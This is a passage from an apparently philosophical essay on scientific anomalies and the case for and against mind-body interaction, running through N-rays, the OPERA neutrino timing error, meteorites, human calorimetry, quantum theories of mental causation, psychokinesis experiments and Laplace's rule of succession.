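In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. X-rays and radioactivity had been discovered recently, so another kind of ray did not seem far-fetched. Blondlot detected N-rays by eye, as a slight brightening of a small spark or a phosphorescent screen. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, many other scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing the rays too. Augustin Charpentier, also at Nancy, reported that muscles, nerves and the human brain emitted them.

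Many physicists elsewhere saw nothing, and Blondlot's supporters said that their eyes weren't sensitive enough. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood went to see for himself. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter Wood then sent to *Nature*. Wood's hosts told him that the screen's brightness changed when a hand blocked the rays. He asked them to say when his hand was in the way, and they never got it right.

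They also showed Wood how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, with bright and dark places less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. The rays had come through a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide, which should have blurred any such detail. When Wood expressed surprise, they told him this was one of the rays' inexplicable properties. He removed the prism in the dark, and they apparently still saw the bright places in the same positions. In another test, the rays from a steel file were supposed to make a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, and the observer noticed no difference.

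Within months almost nobody outside Nancy believed in N-rays, though Blondlot kept working on them for years. The number of witnesses was very weak evidence, because they were all judging faint changes of light and knew what they were supposed to see. The effect disappeared in blind tests, where observers didn't have that knowledge.

### Neutrinos faster than light

The team at the OPERA experiment in Italy worked much more carefully but also made a mistake. The experiment detected neutrinos that had travelled about 730 kilometres through the ground from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second. In September 2011 the team reported that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would, a difference of roughly one part in 40,000. If that was right, they were breaking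 the speed limit in Einstein's theory of relativity.

The team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos and measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. The result easily met particle physicists' standard for a discovery. But that standard only protects against random noise, so it can't rule out a constant error, such as a clock that is always wrong by the same amount.

There was also good evidence against OPERA's result. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and detectors on Earth picked up its neutrinos within hours of the light. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The comparison wasn't conclusive, because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's. When CERN (2011) announced the result, it said that a change to Einstein's theory was unlikely and that other laboratories needed to repeat the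 measurement.

In November 2011 the team tried again with very short pulses of neutrinos, which removed any doubt about when each neutrino had set off. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. The team then began checking the timing equipment in Italy. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) includes these checks and reports two faults. An improperly connected optical cable let less light through, which delayed the time signal to the experiment's main clock by about 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos look early. The clock also ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which partly offset this error.

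The November repeat had used the same cable, so it could not have revealed the problem. A check using muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, confirmed the problem without relying on neutrinos. Some muons fly almost horizontally through the mountain and cross OPERA, then another detector about 160 metres away. Records of these muons showed that the two detectors' clocks had shifted apart by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and come back together in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable.

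After both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was less than the uncertainty. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2012) reports a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds in a new run in May 2012, well within the error. Three other experiments in the same underground laboratory also found that the neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

Most physicists had reasonably suspected a mistake from the start, given how much evidence they had for relativity, but nobody could say where it was. The OPERA team found the faulty cable because they published a result they couldn't explain, asked others to look for errors in it and kept checking their own equipment.

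### Stones from the sky

Scientists can also be too suspicious. For much of the eighteenth century, most educated Europeans dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as superstition. *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* (Marvin, 2007) describes two beliefs that hindered acceptance of the reports: that rock and metal do not fall from the sky, and that space beyond the Moon contains no small bodies. Aristotle and Newton had both supported the second belief.

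In September 1768 harvesters at Lucé in France heard thunderclaps and a hissing noise, saw a stone hit a field and found it too hot to pick up. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris asked three chemists, including Antoine Lavoisier, to examine it. They concluded that lightning had struck an ordinary sandstone on the ground, one rich in the mineral pyrite. A second stone, from another part of France, was very similar, but the chemists inferred only that lightning must be more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite. The Academy was more careful. It published a note about the resemblance and invited physicists to send in anything new.

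The chemists had some excuse, because people had long treasured "thunderstones" that supposedly fell with lightning, and scholars had shown that many of these were fossils or prehistoric axes. In *Lightning-Stones* (1978), the sociologist Ron Westrum argues that this made real meteorites harder to recognise, since scholars didn't want to fall for what looked like an old mistake. He thinks the chemists' verdict then discouraged other scientists and slowed the spread of information.

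After a fireball passed over south-western France in July 1790, stones fell around the village of Barbotan. A mayor sent in a sworn statement that at least 300 citizens had seen it. The editor who published the statement found it sad that a whole town would certify a folk tale, and called the event "a physically impossible phenomenon". No law of physics made it impossible. Such scholars had no experience of stones falling from space, just as Hume's Indian prince had none of frost, and they mistook this for a conflict with the laws of nature.

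The German physicist Ernst Chladni had trained as a lawyer and treated the reports as testimony. He spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen collecting accounts of fireballs and fallen stones from many countries and centuries. The accounts were so alike that he thought the witnesses must be telling the truth. In 1794 he published a book arguing that the stones come from space and turn into fireballs as they rush through the air.

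Chladni's reasoning holds up well in the earlier example of Hume's problem, where one witness's report still left odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the event. A second independent witness makes the odds about even, and a third makes them 1,000 to 1 in favour. The witnesses have to be independent because three hundred neighbours who have talked to each other may provide little more evidence than a few. Blondlot's supporters likewise added little, since they shared one source of error. But Chladni's witnesses, such as a Bavarian brickworker in 1785 and French harvesters in 1768, had not compared accounts.

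In 1802 the chemist Edward Howard supplied better evidence by showing that stones from different falls closely resembled one another, differed from ordinary rocks and contained grains of metal with nickel in them. On 26 April 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. The American Museum of Natural History's *Ernst Chladni and Rocks from the Sky* recounts that Biot interviewed many witnesses to work out the fireball's path. He also mapped the stones' locations and found that they covered an ellipse 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, lined up with that path. His report convinced nearly all the remaining doubters that stones fall from the sky, although scientists argued for decades about whether they came from space, the atmosphere or volcanoes on the Moon.

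More than thirty years passed between the chemists' report on the Lucé stone and Biot's visit to L'Aigle, and in that time people failed to preserve evidence, including the Academy's other two stones from the 1760s. The delay is still easy to exaggerate, since Chladni waited only about ten years, as the New Zealand sceptics' group NZ Skeptics points out. Scholars could reasonably ask for more than testimony, but they mistakenly gave it no weight at all, so each new report met the same disbelief as the first.

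### Anomalies that are still open

The best-known open anomaly in late 2026 is the evidence for dark matter. By Newton's law, stars far from the centre of a galaxy, beyond most of its visible matter, should orbit more slowly the further out they are. A star at twice the distance should move at about 71 percent of the speed. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and others found that the speeds hardly fall at all. Either galaxies contain a great deal of matter that nobody can see, or gravity works differently on that scale. Astronomers faced the same choice with Uranus and Mercury.

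Most physicists favour dark matter, which is unseen and has about five times the total mass of ordinary matter. They have more evidence for it than Le Verrier had for Vulcan. The same amount of dark matter that explains the pattern in the oldest light in the universe also helps to explain how galaxies formed. In the Bullet Cluster, where two groups of galaxies have collided, most of the ordinary matter is gas that slowed down in the middle. Yet the bending of light from behind the cluster shows that most of the mass kept going, which is hard to explain by changing the law of gravity alone.

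The main alternative to dark matter comes from the physicist Mordehai Milgrom, who proposed in 1983 that gravity weakens more slowly with distance where it is already extremely weak. His rule predicts the speeds of stars in many galaxies very well from the visible matter alone, but it still requires some unseen matter to account for clusters of galaxies. Physicists have searched for dark matter particles for decades with detectors deep underground, but they have not yet made a confirmed direct detection like Cowan and Reines's detection of the neutrino.

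Cosmologists also disagree about how fast the universe is expanding. Measurements of relatively nearby stars and exploding stars tend to give about 73 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light years of distance. The oldest light, interpreted with the standard theory, gives about 67, and some methods give results in between. The disagreement could come from an error in measuring distances or from something missing in the theory.

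A third anomaly may turn out to be a mistake in a calculation. For years the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, seemed slightly more magnetic than the Standard Model predicts. In 2025 an international group of theorists adopted a prediction that agrees with the measurements, based on newer supercomputer calculations. Physicists still have to explain why an older method, which relies on data from particle collisions, gave a different answer.

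These anomalies do not directly support interactionism, since they concern galaxies, the expansion of the universe and particles in a magnet. But they show that physicists can keep studying an unexplained result for decades without abandoning the law it appears to violate.

### The cases by outcome

Some of the cases don't fit neatly under one heading, such as the meteorites, which broke no law at all.

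| Case | What seemed to fail | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | Newton's law of gravitation | Law kept | Astronomers saw Neptune and later measured its mass |
| Brownian motion | Second law of thermodynamics | Law kept, as a statistical law | Perrin confirmed Einstein's formula |
| Heat of radium | Conservation of energy | Law kept, but mass is not conserved separately | Chemists found the products of changing atoms |
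| X-ray scattering | Conservation of energy in single events | Law kept | Electrons and X-rays appeared together |
| Beta decay | Conservation of energy | Law kept | Cowan and Reines detected the neutrino |
| Pioneer spacecraft | Law of gravitation | Law kept | The push faded and matched the heat, within the errors |
| Meteorites | Belief that stones cannot fall from the sky | Law kept; the phenomenon was real | Howard's analyses and Biot's report |
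| Newton's gravity | Rule that bodies act only by contact | Law changed | One formula predicted many motions |
| Electromagnetism | Belief that everything physical is matter in motion | Law changed | Maxwell's equations worked without a mechanism |
| Orbit of Mercury | Newton's law of gravitation | Law changed | General relativity gave the missing 43 arcseconds |
| Cobalt-60 | Conservation of parity | Law changed | The electrons favoured one direction |
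| N-rays | Ordinary optics | Error | Observers failed blind tests |
| OPERA neutrinos | Speed limit of light | Error | The team found a badly connected cable |
| Dark matter | Law of gravitation, or the list of known particles | Open | No confirmed detection of a particle |
| Expansion of the universe | Standard theory of cosmology | Open | Methods still disagree |
| Magnetism of the muon | Standard Model of particle physics | Open, perhaps an error in the prediction | Two ways of calculating it disagree |

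## The search for violations in bodies, brains and laboratories

Living animals once seemed to give off more heat than chemistry could explain. In 1783 Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace put a guinea pig in a chamber packed with ice, and its body heat melted about 13 ounces of it in ten hours. They thought breathing was a slow kind of burning, but burning enough charcoal to produce the carbon dioxide the animal breathed out would have melted only about 10.4 ounces. In the 1820s César Despretz and Pierre Louis Dulong measured more carefully but could still account for only about 70 to 90 percent of an animal's heat. Some physiologists thought the nerves or a vital force supplied the rest.

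### Vital force and the calorimeter

The chemist Justus von Liebig argued in *Animal Chemistry* (1842) that all of an animal's heat came from food combining with oxygen. The heat calculated from this source was less than the heat measured, and he blamed the shortfall on wrong figures for the heat that carbon and hydrogen release when they burn. Better figures removed most of the shortfall. Liebig still believed in a vital force. He thought it protected living tissue from oxygen, and that muscles used up this force when they moved.

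Many physiologists had supposed that a vital principle could suspend the ordinary forces in a body and release them again. Hermann von Helmholtz objected that this would allow perpetual motion. If something could switch off a stone's weight while it rose and switch it back on while it fell, every trip would produce work from nothing. In the 1840s he showed that a frog's muscle uses up chemicals and warms slightly when it contracts, even outside the frog's body. In 1850 he timed the signal in a frog's nerve at about 27 metres per second, though his teacher Johannes Müller had doubted that anyone could measure it.

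Helmholtz's friends Emil du Bois-Reymond and Ernst Brücke had sworn in 1842 to show that only physical and chemical forces act in an organism. They allowed for new forces if the known ones could not explain something, but only if the new forces also belonged to matter. They had very little evidence for this view at the time, and it served as a default assumption for research. A good test of it in a whole animal came about fifty years later.

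The instrument for this test was a calorimeter large enough to live in. If energy is conserved in an animal, then over any period:

energy in food − energy in waste − energy stored in the body = heat + work

Experimenters find the energy in food and waste by drying samples and burning them in oxygen. They compare the carbon and nitrogen entering and leaving the body to estimate how much energy it has stored. Suppose a man eats 2,500 kilocalories, passes 200 in his waste and puts on 11 grams of fat, worth about 100. The other 2,200 must come out as heat and work. Water running through pipes in the chamber carries heat away, and experimenters calculate the amount from the water's flow and rise in temperature. They add the heat used to evaporate sweat and moisture from the lungs. If the man pedals a bicycle, they measure that work too.

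In 1894 Max Rubner published results from dogs he had kept in such a chamber for a total of 45 days. He calculated that the dogs should have produced 17,406 kilocalories and measured 17,350, a difference of about 0.3 percent. For shorter periods the gap was as large as 3 percent, with the measured figure sometimes above the calculated one and sometimes below it.

Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict did the same with people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut around 1900. Their volunteers spent days at a time in a copper-lined chamber about two metres long and just over a metre wide, resting or riding a fixed bicycle. To check the apparatus, the experimenters burned a known amount of alcohol inside it and recovered almost exactly the expected heat. Energy in and energy out sometimes differed by a percent or two in a single experiment, but over the whole series they agreed to within half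 a percent. Benedict and Thorne Carpenter later put 22 students in a calorimeter and found that they gave off almost the same amount of heat while sitting an examination as while copying out text.

Vitalism survived these results. In the 1890s the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each grew into a small but complete larva. He argued that no machine could do that after being cut in half, so something non-physical must guide development. He called it entelechy and specified that it added no energy but only held back some of the chemically possible changes. Learning how cells work removed the need for entelechy. Eduard Buchner had shown in 1897 that juice pressed from dead yeast ferments sugar, and biologists later discovered the structure of DNA and the chemical signals by which the cells of an embryo affect one another.

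Spurrett argues in *The Completeness of Physics* (1999) that this history has made it steadily more credible that a few physical forces account for everything physical that happens. He points out that this would not by itself settle what the mind is, because an epiphenomenalist can accept it too.

### What a Cartesian would have predicted

Broad knew about the human calorimeter experiments and called them "completely irrelevant" to whether the mind acts on the body. He argued that a mind might redirect energy without adding any, but this argument does not work well. Pitts gives a better reason, which is that Descartes thought of the body as a machine and would have predicted these results. The results do count against the Romantic vitalists, who thought that life itself was special and so had reason to expect something odd in a muscle or a stomach.

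The size of the errors supports Pitts. Half a percent of a person's daily energy is about 48,000 joules. Raising the voltage in a short stretch of nerve fibre enough to make it fire takes roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. A mind that created this energy from nothing could make each of the brain's 86 billion neurons fire more than 10,000 times a second, all day, without Atwater and Benedict detecting it. Real neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second.

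The calorimeter would almost certainly have shown an energy balance whether or not minds act on brains, so its Bayes factor on that question is barely above 1. It does rule out a mind that powers the muscles directly. It also ruled out a family of special forces that people had once thought natural, and physicalists can fairly cite that as lowering the prior probability of another such force. Testing interactionism, however, requires looking at neurons.

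### The smallest push that could fire a neuron

The voltage inside a resting neuron is about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. If something raises the voltage to about −55 millivolts at the start of the axon, the neuron's output fibre, channels in the membrane open and let in sodium ions. This starts a pulse that travels down the axon to a synapse, where it may cause a tiny sac called a vesicle to release a chemical transmitter that affects the next neuron.

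Physiologists understand well how nerve cells produce and carry electrical pulses. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the currents through the membrane of a squid's giant axon, and in 1952 they published equations describing them. They used the equations to calculate that a pulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly fed the same fluctuating current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, and the neurons fired at the same times on each run to within about a thousandth of a second. This is what neurons should do if only physics affects them. But an interactionist will say that a mind is unlikely to be found in an isolated squid axon or a slice of rat brain.

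In 1999 the biologist David Wilson asked how large a disturbance a non-physical mind would have to make, and whether that disturbance could in principle be small enough to escape notice. In the summary of his paper that Pitts quotes, he considers several ways the mind might act: opening sodium channels directly, releasing transmitter, opening the channels that transmitter normally opens, and altering the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

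The limit Wilson used comes from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In the version for energy and time, the uncertainties obey

ΔE × Δt ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Some dualists have hoped that a mind could break the conservation of energy by an amount ΔE, provided it put things right within a time of about ħ/(2ΔE). Wilson found that every way of setting off a neuron needed too much energy for too long. Burns, in *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle*, explains why. Eccles had suggested in 1970 that the mind shifts vesicles very slightly, but a vesicle is far too heavy for any useful shift to fit within the limit.

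The neuroscientist Clarke reached the same conclusion in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014). His figure for the energy that could go undetected within quantum uncertainty, quoted in Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?*, is about 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules for a disturbance lasting 10 microseconds. A molecule's thermal energy at body temperature is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly 800 million times as much.

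For example, a sodium channel opens only when charged parts of it move, with the same effect as carrying about 12 electron charges across the membrane. Changing the voltage by 15 millivolts therefore supplies about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules toward opening the channel, or seven times the thermal energy. To hide that much energy, the mind would have to finish acting within two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), but the channel takes billions of times longer to change shape.

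Clarke argues that if chaos could magnify a much smaller push, as a butterfly's wings are supposed to change the weather, it would also magnify the jostling caused by heat, which neurons have to withstand all the time to work at all.

Wilson and Clarke argue convincingly that the uncertainty principle could not conceal a mind's effects on the brain. The idea was already weak, since most physicists don't think the principle allows energy to be borrowed in this way. But quantum physics also leaves the outcomes of many events to chance, and the energies involved can be large. A decaying uranium atom releases more than a hundred million times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at room temperature, and the theory doesn't determine when the atom will decay.

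### Choosing among chances

In 1992, the physicist Friedrich Beck and John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, based a theory of the mind on this kind of chance. A pulse that reaches a synapse usually releases no vesicle. Beck and Eccles proposed that the release depends on a particle tunnelling through an energy barrier, which quantum physics allows with a certain probability. Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse* quotes them as saying that the intention to act "becomes neurally effective by momentarily increasing the probability" of release. The mind would have to do this at a great many synapses together, because a change at only one would have no effect.

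In *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*, Summhammer (2024) argues that Beck and Eccles should not have described the mind as changing the probability of tunnelling, because that would require altering the barrier, which takes energy. He thinks they should have said that the mind picks an outcome that was already possible. Each possible outcome conserves energy, so picking one breaks no conservation law.

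Summhammer applies the idea to ions colliding with water molecules near the start of an axon. In quantum theory, each collision could send the ion in many different directions. If a mind chose the direction each time, it could steer enough ions across the membrane to make the neuron fire. He calculates that only about 1,800 ions would have to cross in a stretch of axon 4 micrometres long and 4 micrometres wide.

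That number is probably too low. A standard figure for membrane capacitance is 1 microfarad per square centimetre, which means it would take about 47,000 ions to change the voltage by 15 millivolts. The principle is the same, but the mind would have to affect more ions.

The energy for this would come from heat. In a version of the model where ions move along the fibre instead of across the membrane, Summhammer finds that the fluid would cool by 2.6 billionths of a degree, too little for any thermometer to detect in a living cell. But he calculates that the probability of the ions drifting that far by chance is around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A mind that sorted ions would in effect be Maxwell's demon, and Summhammer accepts that anyone who saw the ions move this way could call it a violation of the second law of thermodynamics.

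Burns has a similar theory in which consciousness lines up water molecules so that they knock open the gates of sodium channels. It would take about 80 molecules to break one chemical bond, and Burns estimates that five bonds in each of five gates would have to break, or 2,000 molecules in all. Each would need a partner to collide with, so consciousness would have to influence 4,000. The process would also turn heat into useful work with no other effect, which the second law forbids.

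Henry Stapp, another physicist, thinks that mental effort instead holds a pattern of brain activity in place until the person acts. He proposes that this happens through a quantum effect, which physicists have demonstrated with atoms, in which observing a system over and over can hold it in one state. As Summhammer points out, the brain would still end up doing something that would be very improbable without the mind.

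All of these theories keep energy conserved by giving up the ordinary quantum probabilities. If someone turns a coin over every second time it lands tails, the coin still obeys the law of gravity, but it shows heads about three quarters of the time. Similarly, if minds pick the outcomes they want, then neurons in a conscious brain must fire more often, or at other times, than the Born rule allows, as Summhammer says. These theories are therefore versions of the rule p = f(ψ, M) that Carroll described, though they give no formula for f. They conflict with causal closure as much as an outside force would.

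Clarke objects that heat would swamp any quantum effect in a synapse. The objection is less convincing against Beck and Eccles than against the idea that a mind's influence is hidden within quantum uncertainty, because a small bias in the same direction at many synapses adds up, while random noise mostly cancels. Suppose that 100,000 synapses each have a 25 percent chance of releasing a vesicle, independently. About 25,000 will release one, typically give or take 137. If a mind raised every chance to 25.5 percent, there would be 500 more releases, nearly four times the usual variation. Yet someone recording from one synapse would need about 67,500 pulses to detect the same bias at three standard deviations, and the mind would have to be exerting its influence during all of them.

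Clarke allows that some quantum effects could be much larger than the ones he calculated, but says nobody has shown that they matter in the brain. The review *Quantum biology*, however, describes evidence that tunnelling affects ion channels and the release of transmitter. Even if it does, tunnelling happens at ordinary rates in many materials, and Beck and Eccles's proposal requires the rate to change when someone decides to act. They had no measurement of such a change.

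*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates Eccles's proposal and adds a newer one, the cognitive scientist Tom Froese's "irruption theory" of 2023. Froese suggests that experience affects what happens when the body's physical state leaves several futures open, and he expects brain activity to become less predictable when a person's motives influence their behaviour. A merit of this proposal is that researchers can measure unpredictability. But attention, effort and arousal all change brain activity for ordinary reasons, so a rise in unpredictability would favour Froese's theory only if he could say how large the rise should be after accounting for these.

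### When finding nothing is evidence

No one has observed a neuron violating the laws of physics. This counts against interactionism only to the extent that researchers would have detected a violation if one had occurred.

Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, discuss when failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist. People are right to doubt that there are ghosts partly because nobody has ever found one. But if you only go into your cellar by day, never having seen a bat there is not good evidence that there are none. Physiologists who have found no violations of physical law might be in the same position, or like a man who drops his keys in a dark alley but looks for them under the street light because he can see there.

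Montero and Papineau reply that physicalists needn't defend physiologists' methods in particular, because no other kind of investigation has found a distinctively mental cause either. They consider the objection that we find such causes in our own experience, for instance whenever we decide to stand up. They answer that experience may show that decisions cause movements, but not that decisions are something over and above physical causes. This seems right. It is less clear that adding other methods helps, because if none of them could detect a distinctively mental cause, it makes no difference how many have failed to find one. Montero and Papineau don't claim to have settled the matter. They call a full defence of the inference "a substantial empirical task", and their paper is about something else.

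Montero and Papineau make the physicalist's task easier in one way. Critics had complained that physiologists can't yet explain every bodily movement. Montero and Papineau answer that the argument requires only that extensive research has found no special mental cause.

Koksvik thinks credible evidence for causal closure is lacking, and Pitts lists him with several other philosophers who hold that nobody has looked closely enough at the brain to dismiss dualism. The claim has some merit. In 2025 the American MICrONS project published the most detailed map so far of a piece of mammalian brain, a cubic millimetre from a mouse, with over 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The project also recorded some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive and watching films. But a human brain has more than a million times the volume of that piece, and the recordings showed when neurons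 were active, not whether each one fired exactly as often as its inputs required.

But an interactionist who relies on this has to say that the effect is rare or very small, or that it happens only in a few special places. In a 2009 passage that Pitts quotes, Clarke complains that modern dualists pay attention to studies of brain damage and ignore the branches of neuroscience that explain how neurons work. The only dualism he found "even remotely defendable" had a soul that acts on the brain for a few purposes, such as free will. Clarke was a Christian, so he was unlikely to be looking for reasons to dismiss the soul. But a soul this limited conflicts with what most people drawn to interactionism believe. They think every pain and every taste of chocolate has physical effects, and effects that common should be easier to find.

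In *Turning the Tables*, Cucu, who worked with Pitts on energy conservation, argues that the evidence favours interactionism. He reports that no neurophysiologist has directly studied whether voluntary actions have a complete physical explanation. Such an explanation would have to include why the first neurons in the sequence begin to fire faster. Cucu reviews the known ways of exciting a neuron and finds none that could start a voluntary action while conserving energy. He counts this in favour of interactionism because an interactionist expects energy not to be conserved there.

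Cucu is right that this is the place to look, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Some neurons fire without any input, because ions leak through their membranes until they reach the threshold, and the energy comes from pumps that run on food. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that random fluctuations in brain activity, drifting upwards until they cross a threshold, can reproduce the slow build-up before a voluntary movement. That may not be the whole explanation, but it is the sort of physical candidate Cucu says is missing. He also has no measurement of energy appearing from nowhere, only a gap in what physiologists have explained, and Montero and Papineau had already said that there are many such gaps.

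Summhammer at least describes an experiment. One could record the voltage in a neuron that starts an action, and in the neurons that feed into it, to see whether the first neuron ever fires without its usual causes just when the person reports making a choice. He admits that this would be "challenging, to say the least", because thousands of neurons feed into each one. He also imagines placing a tiny capsule of salt water next to the neuron, in case the mind's influence extends that far and makes the ions inside the capsule drift. A clear result from the recordings would be more useful than all the calculations of how much a mind could do undetected.

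### Random devices

Some researchers have looked for the mind's influence outside the body instead. People have long told stories about mediums who could make tables rise. The philosopher Stephen Braude, who says he saw a table tilt by itself when he was a student, has suggested that the energy might come from the air, which would explain the cold breezes people report at séances. Such events are hard to study, since they tend to happen in dim rooms among friends. In the late 1960s the physicist Helmut Schmidt made such claims easier to test. He built a machine that used radioactive decay to produce random results, and asked people to influence them by wishing. The machine recorded the results, which could then be compared with what chance alone would give.

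Robert Jahn, the dean of engineering at Princeton University, started the largest programme of this kind in 1979. His machine turned electronic noise into a stream of ones and zeros, in effect tossing 200 coins at a time. The average should be 100 heads. Before each run, a volunteer sitting in front of the machine had to state whether they would try to raise the number, try to lower it, or leave it alone.

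Over twelve years, 91 volunteers completed about 2.5 million of these trials. The average was 100.026 when they tried for high numbers and 99.984 when they tried for low ones. The gap amounts to about one toss in 10,000 going the way the person wanted. With so many trials, chance should produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 repeats of the experiment. Burns relies on the Princeton team's 1997 review of these results when she says laboratory evidence "establishes" psychokinesis, the power of the mind to move or affect objects.

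Jahn's team then ran the replication critics had asked for, using a design agreed with two German laboratories, at Giessen and Freiburg. Each of the three laboratories collected 250,000 trials for every instruction, with 227 volunteers in all. If the Princeton effect was real and the same size, the combined difference between high and low should have been about 3.6 standard errors, but it was less than one. The teams reported in 2000 that the effect had fallen short by a factor of about ten. They also described some odd patterns elsewhere in the data, but they had not predicted them, and anyone who searches enough data will find some.

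In 2006 Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller combined 380 studies of people trying to influence random number generators. Overall, they found a statistically significant effect of well under one extra success in a thousand. But smaller studies tended to have larger effects, and the three largest studies together showed a slight effect in the direction opposite to the one intended.

This is the pattern to expect if researchers publish their successes and not their failures. In a study of 1,000 tosses, a person needs about 52.6 percent heads for a result that most journals would count as significant, while in a study of a million tosses 50.08 percent is enough. So if only significant studies are published, the small ones will all seem to show big effects, even if there is no effect. Bösch and colleagues ran a simulation in which such selective publication produced much the same pattern.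 Dean Radin and other parapsychologists replied that this would require about 1,500 unpublished studies, which they thought far too many for such a small field. They also suggested that the mind might affect the result of a whole session rather than each toss, so that larger studies would show a smaller effect per toss. That is possible, but it makes the claim harder to test, and nobody had proposed it as a fixed rule before the studies began.

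Preregistration addresses the file-drawer problem, in which null results go unpublished, because researchers announce a study and its planned analysis before collecting data. In 2018, Markus Maier, Moritz Dechamps and Markus Pflitsch published a preregistered online study with 12,571 participants. A quantum device chose at random whether to show each person a pleasant or an unpleasant picture, and did this 100 times per person. If people's wishes had any effect, pleasant pictures should have appeared more often than expected by chance. They did not, and the Bayes factor was about 10 in favour of no effect.

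That is good evidence against an effect of the size Maier and his colleagues were looking for, but it can't exclude one as small as Princeton's. With about 1.26 million pictures, chance alone would shift the percentage of pleasant ones by around 0.045 percentage points, and the Princeton volunteers had shifted their coins by only about 0.013. The three-laboratory study is the better test of Jahn's claim because it used the same kind of machine and had enough trials.

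Success in these experiments would have been strong evidence against physicalism, but their failure is much weaker evidence against interactionism. Summhammer asks why a mind that can steer ions in the brain shouldn't also steer air molecules to float a piece of candy up to the person's mouth. He answers that the information about the candy is in the brain, so we should expect the mind to act there. Most interactionists have always said that a mind moves only its own body, so they, like physicists, expected Jahn's machine to produce an average of 100.

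### Libet's slab of cortex

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet was famous for finding that brain activity builds up before people are aware of deciding to move. He nevertheless thought that experience might be a separate field, which the brain produces and which can in turn affect the brain. In 1994 he proposed an experiment inside the brain to test whether this field could cross a gap that nerve signals can't.

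Libet proposed an experiment on patients who need a piece of cortex removed, for example to treat epilepsy. Before removing it, surgeons would cut every nerve connection between that piece and the rest of the brain but leave its blood supply, so that it stayed alive in place. Someone would then stimulate the isolated piece and ask the patient, who would be awake, whether they felt anything. If the piece came from the area for touch and the patient reported a tingle in the hand, the signal behind that report could not have left the piece through nerves. Libet also wanted to see whether the patient could change the activity in the isolated piece by willing it.

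This proposal is much better than most in the field, because it specifies a procedure and a criterion for success. It would need careful controls, since electric current can spread through tissue, chemicals can travel in the blood, and neurons affect their neighbours through weak electric fields. In 2019 Dominique Durand's group in Ohio cut a slice of mouse hippocampus in two and found that a slow wave of activity crossed the cut when the pieces were close together, but not when they were about 400 micrometres apart. A tingle in the patient's hand would therefore be weak evidence until someone had repeated the test with a wider gap.

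A failure would be harder to interpret. It would count against Libet's field, but Beck and Eccles could say that the mind had lost contact with the disconnected piece of brain.

Nobody seems to have carried out the experiment, but surgeons do something close to its first step when they treat some children with severe epilepsy. They disconnect most of one side of the cortex and leave it in place with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo, Marcello Massimini and colleagues reported recordings from ten such patients while they were awake. The disconnected cortex showed slow waves like those of deep sleep, and in some patients it still did years after the operation. The child being awake was evidently not enough to put the disconnected cortex in a waking state. Libet meant to keep his slab in that state by artificial means, so the recordings did not test his proposal.

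## What the historical record allows us to infer about the mind

David Lewis called the dualism of ordinary people "a worthy opponent" because evidence could refute it, and he predicted that the advance of physical explanation would eventually make it incredible. Koksvik put this passage at the front of his thesis defending interactionism. Lewis was relying on the induction from the history of science, which in its usual form has three premises:

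1. Lightning, fermentation, heredity and many other phenomena once seemed to need more than physical causes.
2. Whenever scientists came to understand one of them, the explanation was physical.
3. Consciousness seems to need more than physical causes today.

We can infer from this record that consciousness probably has a physical explanation too. Like all induction, this inference falls short of proof. But dualists also rely on induction whenever they expect an aspirin to work, so they need a reason to distrust it in this case.

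Koksvik mentions several variants. In one, people used to explain thunder by gods with hammers and now explain it by forces and particles, so they should expect a physical explanation of the mind too. Another starts from the fact that brains contain ordinary matter. Frank Jackson supposedly liked to ask dualists whether they thought that something more than the usual forces acted on the atoms in his brain. Koksvik thinks an interactionist should answer yes.

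### Ten successes and the next case

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for inferences like this in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely at the start, and that the trials are alike, as tosses of one bent coin are. If scientists have settled ten puzzles and all ten had physical explanations, the chance under this rule that the next one will have one too is 11/12, or about 92 percent.

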